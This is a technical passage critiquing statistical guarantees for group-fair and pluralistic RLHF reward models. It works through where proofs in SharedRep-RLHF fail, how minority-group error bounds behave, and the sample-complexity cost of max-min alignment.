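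This case arises whenever one feature always equals 1, and ordinary linear layers include such a feature as a bias term. GPT-2, the backbone of the reward models in Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments, doesn't need the bias term. Its last operation centres the features, rescales each one and adds a fixed offset, so one weighted sum of the features is the same for every text. Unless that sum is zero, the features can represent a constant exactly. If each group has a separate linear head on frozen features, plain gradient descent never moves the weights along $v$, because every feature difference is perpendicular to it. Each group's constant then depends partly on its head's random initialisation.

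Latham and Moharrami exclude this case by assuming that the feature differences span all $d$ dimensions. Each $\theta_u$ is then unique, and max-min has a single answer under the linear class. But that answer depends on where the features have their origin. Suppose the features of each response in the example are its two rewards, so that A is (4, 0.8) and B is (3, 1.6), with $\theta_1 = (1,0)$ and $\theta_2 = (0,1)$. The differences span both dimensions. Adding 1.4 to the second feature of every response leaves the differences unchanged, so the same $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ fit the data equally well, but the max-min response moves from C to B. The comparison is therefore well defined under the linear class only because the class relies on the assumption that a response with all features at zero is worth the same to everybody, which no comparison data could support or refute.

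#### Measuring from a baseline

Latham and Moharrami state that a floor for the protected group needs a calibrated reward scale, with the floor and the reward measured from the same zero. They don't rely on linearity to set that zero. A developer could, for instance, assign zero to a refusal to answer, but this assumes that a refusal is equally bad for every group.

Their alternative is a floor on the protected group's gain over the reference policy, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_2] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r_2]$. Any constant added to $r_2$ cancels out of this difference. Max-min can use gains in the same way, and *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) lists an egalitarian rule of this kind for bargaining, which measures each side's gain over what it would get if negotiations failed. With a uniform reference policy, the groups in the example start with expected rewards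 of 2.25 and 1.7. The max-min policy over gains then answers C 61% of the time and B 39%, and each group gains 0.14.

This rule treats the reference policy as a fair starting point, which it may not be. If the reference policy always answers A, group 1 already has its maximum of 4. Any change would make group 1 worse off, so the rule leaves group 2 at 0.8. Unlike the fallback in bargaining, which either side can insist on, the reference policy in RLHF is just whatever the earlier stages of training produced.

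One could also measure each group's loss relative to its own best policy, which removes the constant without favouring the reference. In the example, the larger loss is minimised by answering B eight times in nine and A once, so that each group loses 0.89. This favours group 1 because it has more to lose. Brodkey and colleagues also compare each group with its own best, but they use ratios, which still need a zero point. They set it by assuming that utilities lie between 0 and 1.

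Measuring from the reference policy also has the statistical advantage that the reference vector $\nu$ gives the uniform bound. Mukherjee and colleagues omit $\nu$ but remark that their results remain valid with it. Including $\nu$ subtracts $\langle \nu, \theta_u\rangle$ from group $u$'s value. For a single group this is only a constant, but the amount differs between groups, so under max-min it can change which group is worst-off.

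## Estimating a minority group's reward from few comparisons

The most direct way to learn what each group wants is to fit a separate reward model to each group's comparisons, as MaxMin-RLHF does. The error bound for a single reward model then applies to each group in turn. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant factor,

$$\|\hat\theta_u - \theta_u^\star\|_{\Sigma_u} \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 N_u}},$$

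where $\Sigma_u$ collects the feature differences from group $u$'s comparisons alone. This bound on the typical error in the group's reward differences falls with $N_u$, and other groups' comparisons don't reduce it.

Suppose a minority supplies 1% of a dataset's 100,000 comparisons. Its error bound is then ten times the bound for the full dataset. With 100 features, $\delta = 0.05$, $LB=1$, the unknown constant set to 1 and the $\gamma$ that the proof supports, the bound is 0.31 for all 100,000 comparisons and 3.1 for the minority's 1,000. The rewards of two responses can differ by at most 2 here, so even a model that scored every response zero would misestimate that difference by at most 2. The minority's bound of 3.1 is therefore uninformative. A developer would have to collect 10 million comparisons in total to lower it to 0.31 with the minority's share still at 1%.

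If a group has fewer comparisons than there are features, its data can't cover every direction in feature space. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that the bound then controls the error only in the directions the data covers, and they propose using other groups' data for the rest.

### Sharing traits between groups

People who disagree about some things usually agree about others. One group of students may want short answers and another long ones, while both want correct answers. SharedRep-RLHF builds this into the reward model by assuming

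$$\theta_u = S\,w_u.$$

The matrix $S$ has $d$ rows and $K$ columns and is the same for every group. (Mukherjee and colleagues call it $\mathbf{B}$, but here $B$ is already the bound on lengths.) Each column is a possible reward parameter of length at most $B$, and one can think of it as a human trait. Group $u$ has a list $w_u$ of non-negative mixing weights, one per trait, that add up to 1. Maximum likelihood fits $S$ and all the weights together, on everyone's comparisons.

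This could help because it leaves fewer numbers to estimate. With 100 features and 20 groups, separate models have 2,000. Two shared traits reduce that to 220, with 200 in $S$ and one free weight per group. If the larger groups' data are enough to estimate $S$, we only need a small group's comparisons to estimate its own weight between the two traits.

The concentration lemma of Mukherjee and colleagues promises much more than that. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every group $u$,

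$$\|\hat S\hat w_u - S^\star w_u^\star\|_{\Sigma} \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 N}}.$$

(Their version adds $\lambda$ to the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$, with the usual extra term $\lambda B^2$.) Both $N$ and $\Sigma$ now refer to the whole dataset. In the example, the minority's bound drops from 3.1 to 0.31 without any more comparisons. Their sample-complexity theorem for group-fair RLHF uses the error bound from this lemma, so it is stated in terms of $N$ and has no term for any group's share.

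The bound looks implausibly strong because its right side contains neither $K$ nor $U$. According to it, twenty groups with ten traits would be as easy to learn as one group with one reward. The right side also omits $N_u$, even though only group $u$'s comparisons provide information about its weights $w_u$.

### Where the proof goes wrong

The proof, in an appendix to the September 2025 version, follows the proof for a single reward model. Group $u$'s error vector is $\Delta_u = \hat S\hat w_u - S^\star w_u^\star$, and the noise in the $i$-th label, $v_i$, is the true preference probability minus the label.

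As before, the curvature of the loss and the fact that the fitted parameters have a loss no higher than the true ones give

$$\frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_u\sum_{i\in u}\langle z_i,\Delta_u\rangle^2 \;\le\; -\frac1N\sum_u\sum_{i\in u} v_i\,\langle z_i,\Delta_u\rangle.$$

The argument is correct up to this point. The proof then rewrites the right side as the inner product of the noise vector $-\frac1N\sum_i v_i z_i$ with one vector $\Delta(u)$, and the left side as $\gamma\,\Delta(u)^\top\Sigma\,\Delta(u)$. The noise vector is as small as it is for a single reward model, so dividing both sides by the size of $\Delta(u)$ gives the lemma.

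This rewriting is wrong unless all groups have the same error vector. In the double sum, each comparison multiplies the error of the group that made it, so a comparison from the majority contributes $\langle z_i,\Delta_{\text{maj}}\rangle$ and one from the minority contributes $\langle z_i,\Delta_{\text{min}}\rangle$. No common factor comes out of that sum. (The proof also drops a square root and a factor of $\gamma$ near the end, but these slips are easy to mend.)

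The error vectors coincide when $K=1$, because the only weight is then 1 and every group has the same parameter. In this case the lemma reduces to the known result for uniform RLHF.

For larger $K$, we can finish the argument correctly by keeping the groups apart. Let $e_u^2$ be the mean squared error in group $u$'s predicted reward differences, on its own pairs, and $s_u = N_u/N$ its share. The left side of the inequality that the proof starts from is then exactly $\gamma\sum_u s_u e_u^2$. Bounding the noise group by group gives

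$$\sum_u s_u\, e_u^2 \;\lesssim\; \frac{U\,\big(d+\log(U/\delta)\big)}{\gamma^2 N}.$$

When there are few traits and many groups, a standard counting argument for low-rank matrices replaces $Ud$ with roughly $K(d+U)$. Pooling therefore improves the average error over groups, weighted by group share.

A small group's error hardly affects that average. If the weighted average of the squared errors is 0.01, a group with 1% of the comparisons can have a squared error of 1 while everyone else's is zero. Dividing the inequality by $s_u$ gives a bound for group $u$ that again has $N_u$ in the denominator, with a numerator at least as large as in the bound for a separate model, so the inequality does not guarantee that the minority gains from pooling.

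### A group with one comparison

The lemma could be true even though its proof is faulty, so it needs a direct test. The simplest case to check is a group with no comparisons, since the lemma is stated for every group. That group's weights don't appear in the loss, so maximum likelihood may return any values for them. More data from other groups doesn't make this estimate more accurate, yet under the lemma its error would shrink at the rate for the full dataset.

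The lemma still fails if every group has made at least one comparison. Suppose two large groups have supplied millions of comparisons, and each has only one trait, so both traits are practically known. A third group shares the second group's taste but has made only one comparison. Trait 1 favours response $y$ by 1, and trait 2 favours $y'$ by 1.

The third group's annotator chooses $y'$ 73% of the time. In the other 27% of cases, the label favors trait 1. Likelihood then rises with the weight on trait 1, so the fit puts all of the weight there. The predicted reward difference is $+1$ and the true one is $-1$, an error of 2. If pairs like this make up a fixed fraction of the data, the error in the lemma's norm stays above a fixed level however large $N$ gets. Under the lemma, such failures have probability at most $\delta$, for instance 5%, but here they happen 27% of the time.

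### With two groups, sharing changes nothing

The experiments of Mukherjee and colleagues each have two groups, with $K=2$ traits for film reviews and dialogue and $K=16$ for school mathematics. Because the number of traits is always at least the number of groups, the shared representation imposes no restriction in these experiments.

To see this, suppose $K\ge U$ and let $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_U$ be any parameters of length at most $B$. We can make $\theta_u$ the $u$-th column of $S$, fill any spare columns with zeros, and give group $u$ a weight of 1 on its own column, so every combination of group rewards fits the assumption. Conversely, a weighted average of columns of length at most $B$ also has length at most $B$, so the shared model can't produce any rewards that separate models couldn't.

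The likelihood is a sum over groups, and group $u$'s term depends only on $\theta_u$. Each $\theta_u$ can be any vector of length at most $B$, so maximising the sum maximises each term separately. SharedRep estimation and separate estimation therefore return the same $\hat\theta_u$, provided both use the same length bound and each group's comparisons span all $d$ directions, so that the maximum is unique.

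This contradicts the lemma even for groups with plenty of data. Suppose group 1 has 1,000 comparisons and we add 999,000 from group 2 on the same kinds of pairs. The estimate for group 1 does not change, but the lemma's bound on its error shrinks by a factor of about 32.

Mukherjee and colleagues describe separate estimation as the special case of their framework in which groups have no trait in common. But when $K\ge U$, their method is the same as separate estimation no matter how much the groups have in common. With two groups, the methods therefore differ only when $K=1$, which is uniform RLHF.

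The film-review experiment shows why the intuition about common traits fails here. The simulated majority wants short reviews, while the minority gives positive sentiment a weight of 70% and shortness a weight of 30%. The majority's labels help with the shortness term because they show how the features encode length. But those labels depend only on length, so they carry no information about sentiment, and the minority's own comparisons still have to determine a direction in all $d$ dimensions.

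Any advantage of the shared model in these experiments must come from something else. The reward model is a network with a linear layer that both groups share, followed by one output unit per group. Training lasts three to five passes over the data, which may not be enough to maximise the likelihood. The majority's comparisons adjust the shared layer during training, and this may help the minority. The lemma can't explain such an effect because it applies only to exact maximisers.

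### A bound for many groups

A sounder analysis of the same idea came a year earlier, from Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, the first version of *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*. They consider $M$ parties with $n$ comparisons each, and rewards built from $r$ common directions. In the notation for groups, $M$ is $U$, $r$ is $K$, $n$ is $N_u$ and $Mn$ is $N$. The weights on the common directions may be any numbers, including negative ones. Their 2024 theorem bounds the squared error for every party at once:

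$$\|\hat\theta_u-\theta_u^\star\|^2_{\Sigma_u} \;\lesssim\; \frac{K^2}{N_u} + \frac{dK^2\log d + K\log(U/\delta)}{N}.$$

The hidden constant includes the factor $\gamma$. Unlike the SharedRep lemma, this formula separates what a group has to learn alone from what all groups can learn together. The $K^2/N_u$ term comes from estimating the group's own weights. The term with $dK^2\log d$ comes from finding the common directions, and comparisons from every group help reduce it.

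The proof starts with the bound on total error over all parties from the end of the corrected argument for SharedRep. To bound each party's error, Zhong and colleagues use the Davis-Kahan theorem, which limits how far the main directions of a matrix can turn when its entries change slightly. The theorem shows that the estimated directions span nearly the right subspace, so only each party's position within that subspace remains to be estimated.

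#### The diversity condition

Getting from the total to the individual party requires an assumption that SharedRep-RLHF does not make. Let $\Theta$ be the matrix whose columns are the parties' true parameters. Zhong and colleagues assume that the $K$-th largest eigenvalue of $\Theta^\top\Theta/U$ is positive and that the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the $K$-th stays below a constant. There must therefore be at least $K$ parties, and together they must use all $K$ directions to a similar degree.

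Suppose 99 of 100 groups care only about correctness, and one cares only about tone, an unrelated direction. The two eigenvalues are 0.99 and 0.01, a ratio of 99. As more correctness groups join, the ratio grows without limit. The assumption fails because only the tone group's comparisons provide information about what "good tone" means.

So the theorem helps a minority that mixes common tastes in unusual proportions, but not one whose taste nobody else shares. For example, it helps a minority that puts most of its weight on tone when many other groups give tone some weight.

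#### How many groups it takes

A minority group's comparisons have to estimate only about $K^2$ unknowns instead of $d$ when estimating the common directions adds little error per group. This added error is at most $K^2/N_u$ when $U\ge d\log d$, for any $K$. With $d=100$ features, that condition requires about 460 groups of equal size.

Some gain is possible with fewer groups. To calculate it, one first has to choose between two versions of the theorem, because Zhong and colleagues changed the rate in their 2026 rewrite. The main theorem there reads

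$$\|\hat\theta_u-\theta_u^\star\|^2_{\Sigma_u} \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{N_u}\left(K^2 + \frac{dK^2\log d}{U} + \log\frac{U}{\delta}\right),$$

while a theorem in the appendix still has the 2024 rate. The difference lies in the last term, which no longer shrinks as groups join.

The new rate is more credible than the 2024 bound, which can't hold for very many groups. Suppose we knew the common direction exactly and $K=1$, so each group has a single number left to estimate. Its squared error is typically of order $1/N_u$, but the largest squared error among $U$ groups is of order $\log U/N_u$, because more groups mean more chances of an unusually large error. The 2024 bound covers all groups at once but approaches a multiple of $1/N_u$ as $U$ grows, so it eventually falls below that largest error.

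The table shows the ratio of the 2026 bound to the corresponding bound for separate models, $(d+\log(U/\delta))/N_u$, with 100 features, $\delta=0.05$ and all unknown constants set to 1. Values below 1 favour sharing.

| Groups of equal size | $K=2$ | $K=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0 | condition fails |
| 20 | 0.96 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.42 |

A value above 1 can reflect a loose bound rather than harm from sharing. With two groups and $K=2$, for example, the table gives 9.0, but the true ratio is 1 because the two methods give identical estimates. The table suggests that a provable gain takes at least dozens of groups, and well over a hundred with five directions. The entries are ratios of squared errors, so 0.28 corresponds to an error bar about half as wide.

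The $K^2$ term is probably also larger than necessary. If the common directions were known, fitting the $K$ weights would be ordinary logistic regression with $K$ features, and the number of samples needed would scale roughly as $K+\log(1/\delta)$.

#### Small and unequal groups

Zhong and colleagues conclude from their theorem that on the order of $r^2$ samples can be enough to learn an individual party's reward. But the theorem also requires $n$ to be much larger than $d+\log(M/\delta)$, so that each party's comparisons cover all the features. With $d=100$ features and $r=2$ directions, $r^2$ is only 4, but the theorem applies only if each party has at least several hundred comparisons. That is enough data to fit a separate model for each party with some success. The theorem gives no guarantee for a group with fewer comparisons than features, where sharing would help most.

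The 2024 theorem also assumes that every party has the same number of comparisons, so it doesn't cover a minority group with fewer comparisons than the others. The 2026 version allows unequal numbers by replacing $n$ with the smallest party's count throughout. This is valid because one could always discard comparisons until every party has as many as the smallest, but the resulting bound doesn't improve when larger parties have more comparisons.

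Suppose 99 groups have 10,000 comparisons each and one group has 1,000. The dataset holds 991,000 comparisons, but the bound is the same as if it held 100,000. Collecting ten times more comparisons from the large groups would not change the bound for the small group. This theorem therefore doesn't show that a minority benefits from a data-rich majority either, which SharedRep-RLHF set out to prove.

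#### Shared low-rank adaptation

Both theories assume fixed features and a reward that is linear in them. Developers often also train the network that produces the features, commonly with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each large weight matrix and learns a correction to it that is the product of two thin matrices. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) gives each user such a correction but shares part of it across all users.

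Its theory does not assume a linear reward. The proof approximates the reward by a Taylor expansion in the network's parameters and bounds the remainder. It also shows that shared LoRA modules can approximate the best low-rank structure of the true parameter matrix. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, the method predicted preferences with 74.65% accuracy using Llama-3 8B and 66.93% using GPT-J 6B, compared with 73.25% and 66.13% for the best earlier methods.

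A condition similar to the one on $K$ and $U$ applies here. If the shared matrix has enough columns to hold a separate correction for every user, sharing it does not restrict those corrections. In theory, sharing again helps only if there are many users whose corrections overlap.

### Does shared estimation beat separate estimation?

Besides the lemma, Mukherjee and colleagues state a theorem that compares the two methods directly. For one group $u$, each method computes the pessimistic policy for that group's reward alone, without a KL penalty. The loss of a policy is the best achievable reward for the group minus the reward the policy gets. If the two policies differ, the theorem says that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

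$$\text{loss}_u(\text{separate}) - \text{loss}_u(\text{shared}) \;\ge\; \rho_{\min}\,\xi_u - 2\,\eta_N\,\bar\kappa.$$

Here $\rho_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest prompt, $\eta_N$ is the error bound from the lemma, and $\bar\kappa$ is the average coverage norm of the separate policy's responses. With good coverage, $\eta_N\bar\kappa$ vanishes as data accumulate, and a constant advantage $\rho_{\min}\xi_u$ remains for the shared method. Everything therefore depends on the reward gap $\xi_u$, which the authors assume to be positive:

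$$\xi_u = \inf_{S,\,w}\;\max_x\;\min_{y\ne y'}\big|\langle \phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y'),\,Sw\rangle\big|.$$

For a given reward and prompt, the separation is the smallest reward difference between any two responses. Each reward in the class has a largest separation over all prompts. The gap $\xi_u$ is the smallest of these largest separations across the class.

The assumption never holds for the class that Mukherjee and colleagues use. They require only that the columns of $S$ have length at most $B$, so the class includes $S=0$, which gives every response a reward of zero. All reward differences then vanish, so $\xi_u=0$ in every case. They call the assumption very natural because otherwise there could be models that can't tell responses apart, but $S=0$ is such a model.

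With $\xi_u=0$, the right side of the theorem's inequality is never positive, so the theorem guarantees only that the shared policy is at most slightly worse than the separate one. Pessimism already gives this guarantee against any competitor whose responses the data cover, and here the guarantee would still need the lemma.

#### Trying to save the gap

The theorem could exclude all rewards close to zero, but when $K\ge2$ this takes more than excluding $S=0$, because two opposite columns with weights of ½ also cancel. Even if we evaluated the gap only at the group's true reward, it would still be tiny. All rewards lie between $-LB$ and $LB$, so if a prompt has $m$ possible responses sorted by reward, at least two neighbours are within $2LB/(m-1)$ of each other. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which gives about $10^{47}$ responses of ten tokens. With $LB=1$, the gap is then at most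 about $2\times10^{-47}$, and the theorem multiplies it by the probability of the rarest prompt.

Two steps of the proof also fail, even when the set of responses is small and the gap is sizable. One of them relies on the claim that if $A$ is nonnegative and $A \ge x$, then $A \ge |x|$, which is false when $A=0.1$ and $x=-5$.

The other error is that the maximum over prompts includes prompts where the policies agree. Suppose two policies agree on a prompt whose responses differ in reward by 1, and disagree on another prompt whose responses differ in reward by 0.001. Their expected rewards differ by at most 0.001. The proof would put the difference at $\rho_{\min}$ times 1, because it uses the reward gap from the prompt where the policies agree.

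A much simpler statement does hold. Let $g$ be the smallest difference, over prompts, between the group's true reward for the best response and for the runner-up. If the shared method picks the best response to every prompt and the separate method misses it on at least one, the separate method loses at least $\rho_{\min}g$ more. But this assumes that the shared method gets every prompt right and the separate method does not, which is what a comparison theorem should establish.

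### What would work for a small group

Using the larger groups in a more limited way gives a provable gain for a minority. Suppose $K$ large groups have rewards $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K$, and the minority's reward is a linear combination of them, $\theta_u=\sum_v c_v\theta_v$.

1. Fit a separate reward model to each large group.
2. Freeze these models and fit only the coefficients $c_v$ to the minority's comparisons.

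The minority now has $K$ unknowns. It also inherits the errors of the large groups' models, each multiplied by the size of its coefficient. If all groups compare the same kinds of pairs, and leaving out constants and factors of $\gamma$, the minority's error is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{K+\log(1/\delta)}{N_u}} \;+\; \sum_{v}|c_v|\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{N_v}}.$$

This bound follows from applying the single-group bound with the frozen models' scores as features, then using the triangle inequality to account for the inherited errors. Unlike the bound of Zhong and colleagues, it doesn't require the minority to have more comparisons than features, and it improves whenever the large groups supply more data.

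In the dataset from the beginning, the minority has 1,000 comparisons and each of three large groups has 33,000. If the minority's reward is the plain average of the other three, then with 100 features and $\delta = 0.05$ its error bar is 0.133, of which 0.077 comes from the coefficients and 0.056 from the inherited errors. This is 2.4 times narrower than the 0.32 of a separate model for the minority, compared with the factor of ten in the SharedRep lemma. With 1,000 features, the error bar is about 0.25, compared with 1.0 for a separate model.

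Separate estimation uses only the minority's comparisons, so the lower bound of Zhu and colleagues applies with $N_u$ in place of $N$, and the worst-case error is at least of order $\kappa\sqrt{d/N_u}$. The recipe can guarantee a smaller worst-case error when $K$ is far below $d$ and the large groups have enough data. On an easy problem, the separate model may do just as well.

The recipe doesn't help in the experiments with two groups, because with only one large group it requires the minority's reward to be a multiple of the majority's. The two groups would then rank all responses in the same order or in exactly opposite orders. More generally, if part of $\theta_u$ lies outside what the large groups' rewards can express, fitting coefficients leaves an error that more data from those groups can't remove. Learning an arbitrary minority reward to within an error of $\varepsilon$ still takes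 on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons from the minority's own members, however many the other groups supply.

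## The added cost of identifying the worst-off group

The best policy under the max-min objective depends on which group is worst-off, and errors in the estimated rewards can make the wrong group appear worst-off. Mukherjee and colleagues calculate how many comparisons are enough to rule out this mistake. They call that number the price of the max-min objective and compare it with the number for uniform RLHF.

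### The theorem

Their algorithm fits the shared reward model, which gives an estimated reward $\hat r_u$ for every group $u$. It then selects the policy that maximises

$$\min_u \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r_u(x,y)\big] \;-\; \eta_N\,\kappa(\pi) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\eta_N$ is the error bound from their concentration lemma and $\kappa(\pi)$ is the coverage norm of the policy's average features. The middle term is the pessimism penalty, which is the same for every group.

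The theorem compares entropies to measure how hard it is to identify the worst-off group. The entropy of a distribution $p$ over responses is $H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$, where $\log$ is the natural logarithm. It is zero when one response has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log|\mathcal Y|$, when all $|\mathcal Y|$ possible responses are equally likely.

Let $\nu_u$ be the Gibbs policy for group $u$'s true reward, the policy that would be best if only group $u$ mattered, and let $H_u$ be its entropy averaged over prompts. With a uniform reference policy, a group with strong preferences has a low $H_u$ and a nearly indifferent group has a high one. If $u^\star$ is the worst-off group under the best max-min policy, the entropy gap is

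$$\Delta_{\min} = \min_{u\ne u^\star} |H_{u^\star} - H_u|.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, according to the theorem, the trained policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best max-min value if

$$N \;\ge\; \max\left\{N_{\text{MaxMin}},\; O\!\left(\frac{C_\delta\,\kappa^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\right\}, \qquad N_{\text{MaxMin}} = \max_u\, O(\psi_u\,F).$$

The term with $\varepsilon$ is the uniform cost, with $\kappa$ now the coverage norm of the best max-min policy. The other term has two parts. One depends on the data and on $\beta$:

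$$\psi_u = \frac{C_\delta + B^2}{\beta^2}\;\kappa_u^2, \qquad \kappa_u = \max_x\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\nu_u}\|\phi(x,y)\|_{(\Sigma+I/N)^{-1}}.$$

The gap factor $F$ depends only on the entropy gap and the number of possible responses. With $\ell = \log|\mathcal Y| + 2$,

$$F = \begin{cases} (\ell/\Delta_{\min})^4 & \text{if } \Delta_{\min} > 2\ell/e \quad\text{(large gap)},\\[4pt] \exp\!\big(-4\,W_{-1}(-\Delta_{\min}/2\ell)\big) & \text{otherwise} \quad\text{(small gap)}.\end{cases}$$

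$W$ is the Lambert function, which solves $W(z)\,e^{W(z)} = z$. This equation has two real solutions when $z$ lies between $-1/e$ and 0 (Chatzigeorgiou, 2016, *Bounds on the Lambert function and their application to the outage analysis*). The branch $W_0$ is the solution above $-1$, and $W_{-1}$ is the one below. As $z$ approaches zero from below, $W_{-1}(z)$ falls towards minus infinity, so $F$ grows without limit as the entropy gap closes.

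Apart from the small $B^2$ term, $\psi_u$ matches the uniform bound with $\beta$ in place of $\varepsilon$ and a different coverage norm. If the two coverage norms are equal, $N_{\text{MaxMin}}$ is the number of comparisons uniform RLHF would need for an accuracy of $\beta/\sqrt F$. For the same policy, $\kappa_u$ is at least as large as $\kappa$, because features that point in opposite directions cancel in $\kappa$ before the norm is taken, whereas $\kappa_u$ averages the norms of individual responses and then takes the largest average over prompts. As in the uniform bound, more comparisons of the same kind may never be enough if they miss a direction that $\nu_u$ uses.

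### From reward errors to entropy errors

The proof splits the loss into two cases, depending on whether the group $\hat u$ that looks worst-off under the estimated rewards is the true worst-off group $u^\star$. If it is, the argument for uniform RLHF applies and gives the $1/\varepsilon^2$ term. The rest of the proof is meant to show that the other case cannot occur when the confidence bound holds and $N$ exceeds $N_{\text{MaxMin}}$.

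1. An entropy lemma states that the worst-off group is the one whose Gibbs policy has the highest entropy. Finding it then only requires ranking entropies. If every estimated entropy is within $\Delta_{\min}/2$ of the true one, the same group stays on top.
2. A continuity inequality limits how much the entropy can change when probabilities change a little. If $T$ is the total variation distance between two distributions, their entropies differ by at most $T\log|\mathcal Y| + h(T)$, where $h(T)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $T$.
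3. Pinsker's inequality bounds $T$ by $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. Mukherjee and colleagues use $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, which is twice as large and therefore also valid.
4. The KL divergence between a group's true and estimated Gibbs policies is at most about $2\eta_N\kappa_u/\beta$, because the two policies differ only through the error in the reward.

The fourth power comes from taking two square roots. The reward error $\eta_N$ and the bound on the KL divergence both fall as $1/\sqrt N$. Pinsker's inequality introduces the second square root, so the bound on the entropy error falls only as $N^{-1/4}$, apart from a logarithm. Halving this bound therefore takes at least 16 times as many comparisons.

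The Lambert function comes from solving for the largest divergence that the gap allows. Let $s = \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. When $s$ is below $1/e$, the proof bounds the entropy error by $-\ell\, s\log s$, so it needs $-s\log s = \Delta_{\min}/2\ell$. Substituting $s = e^w$ turns this into $w\,e^w = -\Delta_{\min}/2\ell$. Since $s<1/e$ means $w<-1$, the solution is on the lower branch. The required $N$ is proportional to $1/s^4$, which is $e^{-4w}$. When $s$ is above $1/e$, the simpler bound $\ell s$ holds and gives the large-gap formula. (The appendix omits a square when it inverts this bound, but a later line restores it.)

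Audenaert's *A Sharp Fannes-type Inequality for the von Neumann Entropy* proves the continuity inequality for quantum states, which include ordinary probability distributions as a special case. The original has $\log(|\mathcal Y|-1)$ in place of $\log|\mathcal Y|$, and no sharper bound is possible from $T$ and $|\mathcal Y|$ alone. For example, two policies reach this bound if one always gives the same response out of 1,000 and the other moves 2% of that probability evenly onto the other 999. The entropy rises from 0 to 0.24. The theorem depends on the number of possible responses because a small change in probabilities can change the entropy considerably if it spreads over many responses.

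### What the bound comes to in numbers

Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that identifying the worst-off group may take few extra samples when the entropy gap is large. But the gap can't exceed $\log|\mathcal Y|$, and the large-gap regime requires it to exceed $2(\log|\mathcal Y|+2)/e$. The gap can meet both conditions only if $\log|\mathcal Y| > 4/(e-2)$, which requires about 262 possible responses.

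With 1,000 responses, the gap must exceed 6.55, and the maximum is 6.91. If the worst-off group is indifferent among all 1,000 responses, every other group's Gibbs policy must put about 97% of its probability on a single response, assuming the rest is spread evenly. As the number of responses grows, the required gap as a share of the maximum falls towards 74%.

In this regime, $F$ is at most $(e/2)^4$, or about 3.4. If the coverage norms are equal and we ignore constants, $N_{\text{MaxMin}}$ is then at most the number of samples uniform RLHF needs for $\varepsilon = \beta/1.8$.

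Smaller gaps are far more expensive. The table shows $F$ for 1,000 responses, next to the plain fourth power $(2\ell/\Delta_{\min})^4$.

| Entropy gap | Gap factor $F$ | Plain fourth power |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 (large-gap regime) | 3.1 | – |
| 5 | 2,200 | 160 |
| 2 | 860,000 | 6,300 |
| 1 | 36 million | 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 billion | 1.6 million |
| 0.1 | 2.6 trillion | 1.0 billion |

Part of the jump after the first row comes from constants that the formulas omit. Where the regimes meet, the large-gap formula gives 3.4 and the small-gap formula gives 54.6, a ratio of 16. The constants in the proof differ by the same ratio in the opposite direction, so the full bound is continuous.

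The gap between the two columns is a different matter. Mukherjee and colleagues describe the small-gap price as growing like $1/\Delta_{\min}^4$, in the AAAI version as well, because $W_{-1}(-x)$ is close to $\log x$ for small $x$. It is close only in relative terms. At a gap of 0.5, $x$ is 0.028, $\log x$ is $-3.57$ and $W_{-1}(-x)$ is $-5.23$. Multiplying the difference of about 1.65 by 4 and exponentiating gives a factor of roughly 750. The exact relation follows from the definition of $W$:

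$$e^{-4W_{-1}(-x)} = \left(\frac{|W_{-1}(-x)|}{x}\right)^4.$$

Since $|W_{-1}(-x)|$ grows like $\log(1/x)$, the stated rate leaves out a factor of order $\log^4(\ell/\Delta_{\min})$. By the bounds Chatzigeorgiou proves, $W_{-1}(-0.028)$ is between $-5.84$ and $-4.98$, so $F$ is between 450 million and 14 billion and cannot be 1.6 million.

In the earlier example with 100 features, uniform RLHF needs about 930,000 comparisons for $\varepsilon=0.1$. If $\kappa_u$ is also set to 1, with $\beta = 0.1$, 1,000 responses and an entropy gap of 0.5, $N_{\text{MaxMin}}$ is about $1.1\times10^{15}$ comparisons, or more than 100,000 for every person alive.

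This number does not depend on $\varepsilon$. All rewards in the example lie between $-1$ and $1$, so the reference policy is within 2 of the best max-min value without any comparisons. Yet for $\varepsilon=2$, the sufficient number in the theorem is still a quadrillion comparisons. The uniform term is the larger of the two only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.000003.

For the same reason, a smaller uniform term would hardly change the total. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* shows that a known bandit algorithm matches the statistical limit for both weak and strong KL penalties. A similar result for RLHF could lower the $1/\varepsilon^2$ term, but not $N_{\text{MaxMin}}$.

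#### How much of the price comes from the proof

The proof uses the bound $-\ell\,s\log s$, which multiplies two logarithms that the preceding inequality adds, so that the equation can be solved with the Lambert function. Skipping this bound and solving the earlier equation numerically allows $s = 0.021$ at a gap of 0.5, where the theorem needs $s = 0.0054$. Because the number of comparisons grows as $1/s^4$, this lowers $F$ from 1.2 billion to 4.9 million.

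The other change concerns the KL divergence. Let $X = (\hat r_u - r_u)/\beta$ be the scaled reward error. The divergence of the estimated Gibbs policy from the true one is exactly

$$\mathrm{KL}(\nu_u\,\|\,\hat\nu_u) = \log \mathbb{E}_{\nu_u}\big[e^X\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\nu_u}[X].$$

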